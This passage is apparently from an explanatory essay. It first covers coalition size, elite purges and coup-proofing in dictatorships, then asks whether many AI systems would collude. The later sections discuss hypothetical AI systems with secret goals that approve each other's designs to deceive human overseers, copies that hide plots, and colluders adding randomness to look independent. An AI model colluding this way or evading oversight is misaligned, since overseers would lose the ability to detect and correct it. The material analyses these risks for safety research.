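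Supporters who are too easy to replace may not trust the ruler. Selectorate theory assumes that once a ruler has chosen which supporters to keep, they can count on a steady income, but a ruler who can dismiss anyone without consequence has little reason to keep paying. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson argued that a leader can attract more support by organising supporters into a court that could bring the leader down for cheating any of them. On this view, a ruler may gain by making it easier for supporters to act together, which is what the reader's dictator tries to prevent.

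A more basic difficulty is identifying who belongs to the coalition. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in authoritarian countries where formal rules for changing leaders do not exist or do not matter. No document specifies how many generals a dictator needs, for example, and the dictator may find out only when one of them leaves. It is also unclear why a challenger in such a country should need exactly as many supporters as the ruler.

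### When members can expel one another

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006; final version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*) does not assume that institutions fix the coalition's size. In the model, any group that holds more than half of the ruling circle's power can expel everyone else, and those expelled have no further say. The remaining members can then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Each member wants above all to stay in, and after that to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

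Suppose the members differ slightly in power, with no two exactly equal. A coalition of two does not last, because the stronger member expels the other.

In a circle of three, any two members have enough power to expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and because no member is stronger than the other two combined, the circle of three survives.

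With four members, three can safely expel the fourth because they know a group of three will last. With five, three can expel the other two for the same reason. With six, the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power, so they can expel the other three.

A circle of seven is stable. Expelling anyone takes at least four members, but a circle of four, five or six would soon shrink to three. Some of the plotters would therefore be helping to cause their own expulsion, and the others do not have enough power without them. By the same reasoning, each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

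Stability therefore does not rise or fall steadily with size. If a circle of three admits a fourth member, one of the four will lose their place, and it may not be the newcomer. If the four have strengths of 10, 11, 12 and 13, the three weakest hold 33 of the 46 units of power. Each of them has a larger share in that group than in any other group of three, so they expel the strongest member. If one member of a circle of seven dies, three of the remaining six soon lose their places.

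A coalition's stability depends on the expulsion rule as well as the number of members. If expelling someone takes more than two thirds of the power, the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. A coalition of two is now stable because neither member can expel the other alone. A stricter rule leaves smaller gaps between the stable sizes, so a coalition that outgrows one of them loses fewer members before it is stable again.

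The economist Gordon Tullock argued that juntas tend to shrink until one man is left, as members who plot and fail lose their places and someone who succeeds takes over. Like Tullock, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that there are no rules for transferring power and no checks on members who want to remove others. But if members can foresee what will happen after each purge, the shrinking can stop before only one remains. Tullock's conclusion still follows when one member is stronger than all the others combined, as when a member with strength 5 faces two with strength 2 and can expel both without help.

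The exact sizes are unlikely to hold in a real junta, because officers do not know precisely how strong their colleagues are, and those they expel may return with troops. The paper's one modest, testable prediction is that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

In this model, a group with enough people to carry out a plot may still hold back. Four members of a circle of seven have the power to remove the other three, but they don't because one of the four would be removed next. Similarly, a supporter in selectorate theory hesitates to join a challenger who may later drop them. If the four could make an enforceable promise to keep one another, nothing in the model would stop them from removing the other three.

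## What purges, cabinets and divided armies show

The objection to Drexler relies on the claims that real dictators purge their inner circles when they come to power and that a smaller circle makes a coup less likely. Political scientists have compiled records of dismissals, cabinets and security forces in more than a hundred dictatorships. Purges do tend to follow a seizure of power, but the evidence that small circles protect rulers is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite.

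### When dictators purge

A ruler who fears a coup has the most reason to purge his officers but also takes the greatest risk in trying, because officers who see a purge coming may strike first. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested Sharif and taken the main state buildings.

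Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers avoid this fate by purging when their rivals are temporarily too weak to respond. In Sudduth's model, without a purge, a coup would succeed with probability p₁ today and p₂ later. A purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers still have friends in the barracks and their replacements need time to take control. A purge of intensity c therefore leaves today's chance unchanged but lowers the later one to p₂/(1 + c). The officers strike at once if their chance is better today than it will be once the purge takes effect, so the ruler can purge only until p₂/(1 + c) equals p₁.

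Suppose a coup has a 0.2 chance of succeeding now, and the officers expect that chance to recover to 0.5. The ruler can safely purge officers until the later chance is also 0.2, which makes their temporary weakness permanent. The purge also reduces what the ruler must pay to keep them loyal. If winning a coup is worth 80% of the state's resources, because fighting destroys the rest, officers with a 0.5 chance of success need 40% to stay loyal, while officers with a 0.2 chance need 16%. If the officers are stronger today than they expect to be later, even a small purge is too dangerous.

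Sudduth thinks officers are often weak just after a coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support the new ruler, so anyone planning another coup will struggle to convince colleagues that it can succeed. This evidence weakens as allegiances change. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, later launched a coup, but other officers refused to join it and Nimeiry survived.

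To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to identify the years in which authoritarian leaders dismissed, demoted or replaced officers or security ministers who might threaten them. The data cover 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003. Such purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Sudduth reports strong evidence that leaders who took power by coup purged more than other leaders did, especially early in their rule.

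The reader was therefore right about the timing, at least for rulers who seize power by force. Sudduth's account also supports the reader's view of the motive, since these rulers purge to protect themselves from later coups. But they purge when the risk of a coup is low, whereas the comment describes a ruler racing to stop a rebel.

The data are less helpful on the size of the circle, because Sudduth counts a purge whenever a ruler replaces a dangerous general with a loyal one, even though the number of generals may stay the same. In the earlier model, a plotter who needs five recruits from a pool of twenty, each willing with probability 0.2, finds them with probability 0.37. If the ruler replaces ten of the twenty with people who would never join, the probability drops to 0.03. Dismissing those ten and leaving their posts empty would have the same effect on recruitment. A ruler who can identify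 loyal people therefore does not need a smaller circle, and the loyal replacements may also report the plot.

Sudduth's records do help test another explanation, that new rulers are merely removing their predecessors' friends. A second count leaves out purges of officers closely connected to the previous leader or government, and it still includes 303 of the 320 leader-years. But neither count includes officers whom the new ruler punished for openly opposing the coup, so the records understate how often rulers remove the old guard.

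We can't tell from the records how often rulers purge for safety rather than for other reasons. Sudduth included only dismissals of people who were popular enough to be a threat, had opposed the ruler's policies, or were suspected of plotting, and left out those made purely for incompetence. News reports also miss quiet dismissals, and Sudduth had to drop North Korea and several other countries for lack of information. These omissions matter because very secretive rulers may also have unusual ways of controlling the people around them.

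Other researchers count purges differently. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* notes that some authors count a purge only if its targets go to prison or die, while others include demotions. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may lump purges together with reshuffles, even though a minister who moves to another post may have been rewarded.

Researchers also disagree about whether new rulers are safe. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that a successful coup makes another more likely for up to six years. This need not contradict Sudduth, because countries that have just had a coup may have more coups than others even if their new rulers are safer in the first few months than two years later.

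### Whom they purge

*Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) found that dictators who had come to power by overthrowing a whole regime were more likely to purge civilians than members of the military and security services. If their main aim were to leave plotters with fewer recruits, we would expect them to purge soldiers first, since soldiers took part in 96.6% of coup attempts between 1946 and 2020, according to figures cited in the paper.

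Goldring and Matthews studied 289 people who served in 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and revolutionary councils, between 1948 and 2000. These inner circles averaged nine people each. For each person, Goldring and Matthews recorded whether he had access to armed force and whether he had played a major part in the coup that brought the dictator to power.

Goldring and Matthews argue that a dictator needs generals against foreign enemies and popular revolts, so removing one can leave the regime exposed. A civilian minister provides less protection. But a general who helped plan the last coup has shown that he is willing to overthrow a ruler, and dictators were significantly more likely to purge such generals than others with access to force. Goldring and Matthews also predicted a full ranking of who would be most at risk, but the data only partly supported it.

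The main example is the Iraqi coup of July 1968. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, and his fellow plotters Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash became ministers of defence and the interior. Saddam Hussein, another member of the ruling council, persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr dismissed al-Tikriti and later sent Ammash abroad as an ambassador. He had removed the two men he considered his most dangerous rivals, but Hussein replaced him in 1979.

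Two other studies find that a person's position affects their risk of being purged. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (2023), Goldring and Matthews found that dictators were more likely to purge "first-generation" elites, who had valuable connections and had negotiated their roles from a position of strength. Laure Bokobza and colleagues found that after failed coups, dictators tended to dismiss ministers who were high-ranking or held strategic posts, such as defence, and to keep those who were loyal and long-serving.

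A ruler who wanted fewer people around him could start with whoever was easiest to remove. The high risk for civilians fits that motive, but it also fits selectorate theory, since dismissing a civilian saves money without weakening the army. The higher risk for former plotters suggests that rulers also worry about particular people. The studies cover who leaves, but they don't compare rulers who refilled the posts with rulers who left them empty.

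### Do purges prevent coups?

In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) examined all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004. Coups triggered 102 of the 201 regime breakdowns in that period. Purges were associated with a higher risk of a coup, even after they controlled for other known causes. Bove and Rivera argue that a purge reduces the ruler's support among the people who remain.

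Their result seems to contradict Sudduth's claim that rulers purge when it is safe, but both could be right if countries differ greatly in their usual risk of a coup. Suppose the risk in one country is usually 10% a year but drops to 5% just after a coup, while in another it is always 1%. If only rulers in the first country purge, and only in its safer years, then purges coincide with low risk within that country. But a researcher who pools both countries will find a risk of 5% in years with a purge and between 1% and 10% in years without one. Purges will coincide with higher risk in the pooled figures if enough of the years without a purge come from the second country.

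Bove and Rivera also found that coups were less common in autocracies with elected legislatures. They suggest that a legislature lets powerful people bargain with the ruler over policy, which gives them less reason to conspire, and offers supporters of democracy a slower but safer way to pursue reform. A legislature also brings insiders together regularly, which should make plotting easier if the main obstacle is finding allies. The lower risk of coups therefore suggests that giving insiders a reason to stay loyal can matter more than keeping them apart. But a ruler who already feels secure may also be more willing to hold elections.

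### Larger cabinets and longer careers

Cabinets are a more direct measure of size, because yearbooks list the ministers. In *Patronage and Political Stability in Africa* (2009), the political scientist Leonardo Arriola found that African leaders with larger cabinets were less likely to lose power in a coup. He attributes this to patronage. A ministry gives its holder a salary, influence and jobs to hand out, so each new post can tie another powerful person and their followers to the leader.

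Arriola's result is the opposite of what one would expect if extra insiders mainly served as recruits for a plot. But many ministers would be little use to plotters. A president who appoints new ministers of sport, tourism and fisheries adds three people to the cabinet but nobody who commands troops near the palace. The new ministers' followers may even include officers who now have a reason to support the president. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that a large inner circle is dangerous in general, but it is weaker evidence about a circle of generals.

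A cabinet's size is also a poor measure of how long its members have had to build up power. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, collected the names and posts of ministers in fifteen sub-Saharan African countries from 1960 to 2004. In most of these countries, the longer ministers served under a leader, the more likely he was to dismiss them. The chance of dismissal typically rose by about half between the first year and the fifth. In some countries, it later fell again for ministers who stayed in office.

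Leaders followed the opposite pattern, with about a 17% chance of losing office in the first year and roughly half that after ten years. These figures include every way of losing office, so they don't refute Sudduth's claim that a leader who has just taken power by coup runs a low risk of another coup.

Francois and colleagues explain both patterns with a model in which ministers gradually make the connections needed for a coup. A minister can attempt one after accumulating enough "coup capacity", which grows faster in a senior post such as defence or finance. The leader watches this capacity and dismisses ministers who become able and willing to use it. Eventually, however, a coup may no longer be worthwhile for a minister, because a comfortable post under an established leader is worth more than the chance to lead a fragile new regime with a high risk of collapse in its first year.

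The table shows roughly how much time matters in such a model. It assumes that the leader has dismissed nobody and that a minister gains a random amount of capacity each year, averaging one fifth of what a coup requires. The amounts follow the exponential distribution that Francois and colleagues use, but the average of one fifth is illustrative.

| Years each minister has served | Chance that a minister could attempt a coup | Average number of such ministers in a cabinet of 15 | Average number in a cabinet of 30 |
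|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 44% | 6.6 | 13 |
| 10 | 97% | 15 | 29 |

Doubling the cabinet doubles the number of dangerous ministers, but keeping the same people for five years instead of two multiplies that number by eleven. A leader can keep a large cabinet fairly safely by moving people out before they become dangerous. If capacity grows twice as fast in a senior post, a minister there has a 29% chance of reaching the threshold after two years, so the leader needs to watch those posts most closely.

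This way of staying safe harms the country. Ministers who expect to leave soon have a strong incentive to take what they can rather than plan ahead. Francois and colleagues argue that this helps explain the incompetence of many African governments and the theft of public money.

In their model, a minister is dangerous because of his own connections, and the number of colleagues he could recruit plays no part. Dismissals did rise with time in real cabinets, but the explanation depends on the model being right. A leader might also dismiss ministers after a few years because they have proved incompetent, or because other supporters are waiting for a turn. Francois and colleagues compared their model with several alternatives and concluded that it explained the data better.

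*Dominant party rule elections and cabinet instability in African autocracies* argues that how safely a leader can reshuffle a cabinet depends on whether a dominant party, the military or one man rules the country. The same number of ministers or dismissals may therefore mean different things in different countries.

### Who is in the coalition

Rulers can also become more or less safe by changing allies, even if the number of allies stays the same. African governments have often tried to stay in power by buying the support of people in cities. *Rethinking Coup Risk*, a study of political strategies in 44 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2000, argues that this makes them more vulnerable to military intervention, and that leaders who ally with established rural elites are better at preventing coups.

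Insiders may also fail to act together even when a ruler gives many of them real power. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that divided elites may have little influence over a dictator however much power he shares, although researchers had often assumed that sharing power more widely helps elites coordinate against him. A large cabinet whose members distrust one another may be less dangerous to him than a small, united one.

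In a large coalition, each powerful member may also hope that someone else will stand up to the ruler. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, but here it helps the ruler, because the members who stay silent are his potential opponents. In the laboratory, however, larger groups were more likely to contain at least one person willing to act.

### Coalition size and the problem of measuring it

The winning coalition in selectorate theory isn't the same as a cabinet. In 2022, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested whether rulers shrink this coalition when they fear a coup and enlarge it when they fear a revolt. Nobody can observe a ruler's fears directly, so they estimated the risk of a coup and of a revolt from the leader's health and experience, the state of the economy, and existing institutions, then used those estimates to predict how institutions would change.

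The evidence supported both predictions, and institutions were indeed volatile when both risks were high. The estimated risks predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolts did. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this because rulers try to remove threats they see coming, and when they succeed, there is no coup to count.

These results support the reader's claim that rulers respond to the threat of a coup by reducing the number of people they depend on. But they don't show that the response works, since the study predicts changes in the coalition, not any coups that follow. The estimates of fear are also indirect. For instance, an economic slump raises the estimated risk of revolt, but it may push a ruler to reform simply because there is no money left for bribes.

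Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also conclude that purges are a likely response to a high risk of a coup from within the coalition, while Sudduth finds that purges happen when the risk is low. As with Bove and Rivera's findings, part of the disagreement may arise because one study compares countries and the other compares moments within a country. A ruler in a country prone to coups may purge because he expects a future coup, but wait until nobody can fight back.

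*Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that extends selectorate theory, argues that a coup is likely when a ruler's coalition is close to the size that is worst for its own members, which is small or intermediate. On this view, a ruler who shrinks a large coalition may make a coup more likely, unless he can pass quickly through the dangerous range.

All tests of the theory depend on how researchers measure W, the size of the winning coalition. The measure in *The Logic of Political Survival* gives a country one point each for having a civilian government, a chief executive whose selection is at least partly competitive, a selection process open to people outside a ruling family, and competition between established parties. The total, divided by four, can take only five values. Because the measure doesn't count people, two civilian dictatorships can receive the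 same score even if one ruler depends on ten people and the other on a thousand.

The measure can also create a link between small coalitions and coups. Military governments automatically lose a point, and Bove and Rivera note that earlier research found that military regimes were the most prone to coups. Some low-scoring countries may therefore have more coups because soldiers govern them, even if the number of supporters makes no difference.

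In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised how the original tests used this measure. Countries with a high W score are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from coalition size or from democracy more generally. The original tests removed from their measure of democracy whatever it had in common with coalition size, so any effect of what the two shared was attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone included democracy without removing the overlap, many of the results no longer held.

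Gallagher and Hanson also question whether the concept makes sense in dictatorships. The theory may still be right about why rulers prefer small coalitions, but an index based on elections and parties is a poor way to find out whether an inner circle of twelve is safer than one of thirty.

### Adding rivals

Rulers can also protect themselves by adding armed actors and keeping them divided. This is counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing (what rulers do to make a coup by insiders less likely to happen or succeed). James Quinlivan described it in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Each country had a separate force alongside the regular army, such as the Saudi National Guard or Iraq's Republican Guard, and several security agencies that watched the army, the public and one another. Rulers often filled the most sensitive posts with relatives or members of groups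 tied to the regime.

Quinlivan pointed out that the second force only needs to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital, where a coup would take place, so it can be smaller than the army. A few loyal brigades can delay the plotters long enough for other commanders to doubt that the coup will succeed.

Whether an extra force protects the ruler depends on how many forces a coup needs. Suppose the army and the guard would each join a coup independently with probability 0.3. If either can stop the other, a coup needs both, and the chance that both join is 0.09. If either can seize the palace alone, the chance that at least one tries is 0.51, up from 0.3 with only the army. The ruler therefore wants each force to be able to block a coup but not to carry one out alone, which is difficult because both tasks require armed men near the palace.

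A simple count of forces can be misleading because it ignores their relative size. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, who study coup-proofing, use an "effective number" of military organisations, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the troops. Two equal forces give an effective number of 2, but a split of 90% and 10% gives only 1.2. The smaller force adds little to this measure, although by Quinlivan's reasoning it might save the ruler if it is in the right place.

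Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) tested whether counterbalancing works, using new data on states' security forces. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. Officers may see the new force as a threat to their budget and status, which gives them a reason to act before it is ready. This resembles Sudduth's account of purges, in which the danger comes from warning people that they will lose power.

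Attempts and success need separate study because each affects the other. Suppose officers would attempt ten coups, five with a 0.7 chance of success and five with a 0.3 chance. On average, five succeed. A new guard lowers the chances to 0.5 and 0.1, and the officers with a 0.1 chance give up. Of the five remaining attempts, 2.5 succeed on average. The guard has halved the number of successful coups, but the success rate per attempt is still 50%, so someone who looked only at that rate would miss the guard's effect.

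De Bruin's finding is the best evidence here that more actors can protect a ruler, and it fits Drexler's argument better than Arriola's finding does. The extra actors have weapons, separate commanders and a reason to oppose one another, and plotters usually have to overcome or persuade them. Adding colonels to an existing regiment doesn't give a ruler this protection, because the new colonels take orders from the same commander and know the same people.

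The total size of an army is less informative. According to Bove and Rivera, Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that countries with larger militaries had substantially fewer coups, as did countries that spent more on each soldier. A larger army contains more people who might join a plot, but also more who might fight it. Its size may also depend on how much the ruler trusts it, since a ruler who fears his soldiers keeps the army small.

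### Rulers who fear coups change the circle

This last problem affects every comparison between the size of an inner circle and the number of coups. Rulers choose whom to keep partly in response to the danger they face, so the risk of a coup affects the circle's size as well as being affected by it. Comparing large and small circles mixes the two effects.

Suppose that cutting a ruler's inner circle from forty people to twenty reduces the yearly risk of a coup by a fifth.

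| | Dangerous country | Quiet country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with 40 insiders | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly risk with 20 insiders | 8% | 1.6% |
| Size the ruler chooses | 20 | 40 |
| Risk a researcher observes | 8% | 2% |

Suppose two rulers would each be safer with twenty insiders than with forty. The ruler in the dangerous country is frightened and cuts the circle from forty to twenty, while the ruler in the quiet country keeps forty. A researcher comparing the two sees an 8% risk with the small circle and a 2% risk with the large one, and wrongly concludes that small circles are four times as dangerous.

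Arriola's finding could have a similar explanation. If leaders enlarge their cabinets when they fear a revolt and shrink them when they fear a coup, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue, then coups will be more common under small cabinets even if cabinet size has no effect on the risk of a coup. Leaders with plenty of money may also be able to afford more ministries and be safer for other reasons.

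Sudduth's account implies a bias in the opposite direction. If rulers remove people when the risk of a coup is temporarily low and leave some of the posts empty, small circles will tend to appear in safe years. A researcher might then conclude that the small circle made the ruler safer, when the risk was already low before the purge. Researchers can't tell which way a simple comparison is biased unless they know whether rulers shrink their circles mainly out of fear or because they have an opportunity.

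Comparing each country with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a tradition of military rule, but not the effect of changes in the ruler's fears, which may alter the size of the circle within months. Controlling for the economy or past coups helps only to the extent that these reflect what the ruler knows, and a ruler with a secret police may know about a plot that historians never discover.

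Better evidence would come from changes in size that the ruler did not choose. If an accident killed several members of a junta, for instance, researchers could compare that junta afterwards with similar ones that lost nobody. But such cases would be rare, the ruler might refill the posts within a week, and the dead members might have been the ones planning a coup.

The studies support the claim that rulers who seize power often purge early, and give some reason to think that a well-placed rival force makes a coup less likely to succeed. They don't reliably estimate how adding an insider who is no more loyal or powerful than the others would affect the risk of a coup.

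## When many AI systems decide as one

The ministers around a dictator have separate careers, families and grudges, so one of them may balk at a plot that appeals to the others. A hundred AI systems may all run the same model, or different models trained on much the same text, so if one would join a plot, the rest may well join too. In most of the arithmetic so far, we assumed that each actor decides independently. For AI systems, that assumption can lead us to greatly overestimate how much adding actors protects against collusion.

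### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose that with probability c, all n systems decide alike because something they share settles the matter. In that case, they all join with probability p and otherwise all refuse. With probability 1 − c, each decides alone and joins with probability p. The chance that all of them join is then

cp + (1 − c)pⁿ.

The table shows this chance when p is 0.9.

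| Systems | Independent (c = 0) | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

As n grows, the second term of the formula approaches zero but the first stays the same. If c is 0.3, a thousand systems protect the target only about as well as twelve independent ones. A designer who already has thirty systems could add another, which would lower the plot's chance of success from 0.300 to 0.297, or reduce c to 0.2, which would lower it to 0.21.

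The common cause matters even more when each system is unlikely to join. If p is 0.2 and c is 0.3, the chance that all of them join never falls below 0.06, however many there are. The chance that two independent systems both join is lower, at 0.04.

When a plot needs only a few participants, a common cause that makes potential recruits decide alike helps the plot's target. A plotter who needs five recruits from a pool of fifty, each willing with probability 0.2, has a 0.98 chance of finding them if the fifty decide independently. That chance drops to 0.75 if c, the probability that the fifty decide as one, is 0.3. It drops to 0.2 if they always decide as one, because they are then quite likely to refuse together.

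A plot is also less likely to be reported when the systems all decide alike. If each of a hundred systems has a 0.05 probability of reporting it, at least one almost certainly will if they decide independently, but the chance of any report is only 0.05 if they all make the same decision.

Part of c comes from the designer's ignorance. There may be nobody who knows whether a training method has left the systems willing to deceive people, but if it has, they probably all share the flaw. The rest comes from chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might hide a plot on one run and reveal it on the next. Running more copies makes it more likely that one will reveal the plot by chance, but it doesn't help if a shared flaw makes every copy hide the plot every time.

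### How alike different models are

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the usual figure is between 0.1 and 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging equally accurate forecasts, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

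More capable models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make models more diverse.

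Averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models that made rough numerical estimates. The models had an average error in common on each question, and their answers varied almost independently around it. On one set of questions, combining fifteen models did not reduce their shared bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of their size.

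Using any of these correlations as c would be a mistake, because two models that both misjudge an election might not both be willing to deceive their users. But the figures show that a different name and developer are weak evidence of independence.

Correlation also makes collusion hard to recognise. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that shared training data or similar designs can make AI systems appear to be coordinating when they are not. If five critics approve a flawed plan, they may be colluding or may all have missed the flaw. Colluding systems could also add random variation to their behaviour to look independent. They might leave no record of their collusion comparable to the meeting minutes that police can look for when investigating a human cartel.

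### Copies of one model

In the extreme case, the AI systems are copies of one another. Jermyn, who doubted that Drexler's conditions would be easy to arrange, argued that copies might have no reason to betray each other. Suppose two copies face a prisoner's dilemma in which revealing a secret counts as cheating. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will reveal the secret. But if it expects the other to choose exactly as it does, then either both reveal the secret or both keep it, and it will keep the secret because that outcome is better for it. Jermyn knew of no reliable way to build systems that treat the other's choice as fixed.

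Drexler's advice to treat copies as a single source of information for some purposes applies to cases where they give identical answers to identical questions. He accepted that copies might also support each other's deceptions when their questions differ. A copy reviewing a dishonest plan has different inputs from the copy that wrote it, but may recognise what the writer is doing because it would have done the same.

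He thought some safeguards could still work. Copies start with the same knowledge, but if they can't communicate, they can't coordinate on anything that only one of them has learned since. Without a shared clock, they can't easily act at the same moment or in a planned order. Designers can also save a copy's state before questioning it, then rerun it from that point with small changes to see whether its story changes. Unlike a human conspirator, the restored copy won't remember the first interrogation.

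Copies are also easier to test. If a hundred systems will all decide alike, a good test of one shows what the other ninety-nine would do, while a hundred different models would need a hundred tests. This helps only if the model can't tell a test from real use. Otherwise, all the copies may pass the test and then collude.

### Cooperation by prediction

Systems with nothing in common could still act together if they can predict one another. Yudkowsky relies on this in his reply to Drexler, and he had made the argument at more length in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. It has four premises:

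1. There are many AI systems, perhaps twenty, that are far more intelligent than people and want different things.
2. Each would get more of what it wants if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another.
3. Each can model the others well enough to make its own cooperation depend on theirs.
4. People can't model the systems well enough to take part in such a deal.

He concludes that the twenty will cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

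In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a system whose secret goal is to fill the universe with staples designs tiny machines, and one whose secret goal is paperclips checks the designs. The designer doesn't know the checker's goal, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve them. Human overseers see what looks like an independent checker approving the designs.

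The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and a simple calculation shows how much accuracy that premise requires. Suppose a system gains G if every system joins the plot, loses L if it joins and any other system informs, and gets nothing either way if it stays out. Joining is worthwhile if the chance that all the others will join is at least L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, that chance must be at least 90%. A single other system would then need to be at least 90% likely to join, but if there were nineteen others deciding independently, each would need to be about 99.5% likely to join.

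Adding systems therefore makes a plot harder when it depends on the systems predicting each other, but this protection disappears if their predictions are nearly perfect. It also disappears if all twenty reason in the same way, because a system that is 90% sure what one of the others will do is then 90% sure what they will all do.

A later LessWrong post about AIs that are hostile to one another as well as to people argues that very intelligent systems would reason alike. Only one answer to which action will best achieve a given goal is correct, and poor reasoners miss it in many different ways, so the post expects better reasoners to converge on the same methods. It compares these AIs to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate cells. Humanity is like a third suspect, whom the other two know less well and who looks like the liar because he tells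 a different story.

This argument is incomplete because two systems with identical methods will act differently if they have different goals or information, so each would also need to know the other's goals and information. More capable models make more similar errors, which gives the argument some indirect support, but the post is about systems that no longer make errors.

### Drexler's answer

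Drexler rejects the first premise. He writes that calling something "a superintelligence" suggests that intelligence is a thing, like a mind, when it is a property, like skill at prediction. A system could solve problems better than any person without wanting anything that a conspiracy could give it. He points to language models, whose basic training rewards them for predicting text rather than for achieving results in the world. They can imitate people who have goals, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat the model as one of those people.

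That reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because developers have since trained many language models to pursue long tasks as agents. But Drexler does not rely on it alone, and he says his argument places no limit on the systems' intelligence. Even if they have dangerous goals, he expects diverse roles, limited communication and single decisions made without memory to make collusion fragile. In the calculation above, these conditions lower each system's estimate of the chance that all the others will join.

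He also argues that prediction can deter collusion. A system that can work out what other systems are like, he suggests, will realise that some of them are unlike it and have the job of exposing it, so it will correctly conclude that collusion is too risky. Accurate prediction helps a system collude only when the others would in fact join.

Yudkowsky conceded that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a traitor. He doubted that anyone could find such a set with current training methods, which produce systems whose workings their builders don't understand. He could also believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but asked how those weak systems would stop someone else's stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that systems with narrow tasks could still be excellent at engineering and planning defences, and that people could use them to prepare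 before the stronger systems arrived.

The two men therefore agree that the right arrangement would prevent collusion, and disagree about whether anyone could build it.

Yudkowsky also thought that adding checkers could do harm, because systems that watch one another for lies have to think about minds and deception. He would prefer a single system that thinks only about its engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it begins to think about minds at all. In *On heterogeneous objectives*, Paul Christiano (2015) quotes an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that people who can't do something safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it safely with two or more. Christiano thinks this view is an important mistake, and one that is common in one small corner of the world.

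### Would the coalition last?

Jacob Cannell, another commenter on Drexler's post, accepted for the sake of argument that the systems would have goals and asked why they should side with one another. If their goals are effectively random, each wants power for itself, and another AI is as much of an obstacle as humanity is. He expected any coalition among them, which could also include humans, to last only until one member became strong enough to defeat the rest.

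The argument that followed was about whether the systems are in a constant-sum game, in which one player can gain only what others lose. A commenter called TekhneMakre argued that they are not. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each want to control the universe, but people may shut both down before either succeeds.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
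| B gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game between A and B is not constant-sum, because their combined payoff depends on the outcome. If they join forces against humanity and then toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If they betray each other and people shut both down, each gets 0. So both prefer the coin toss, even though they are rivals.

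The result would be different if A's payoff were 1 when it won, −1 when B won and 0 when neither did. The coin toss would then be worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down, so A would gain nothing by joining forces with B. Yudkowsky thought that only systems with exactly opposite goals would have this reason to betray each other, and that nobody knew how to build them. Cannell replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy, since a system that maximises paperclips has an obvious opposite.

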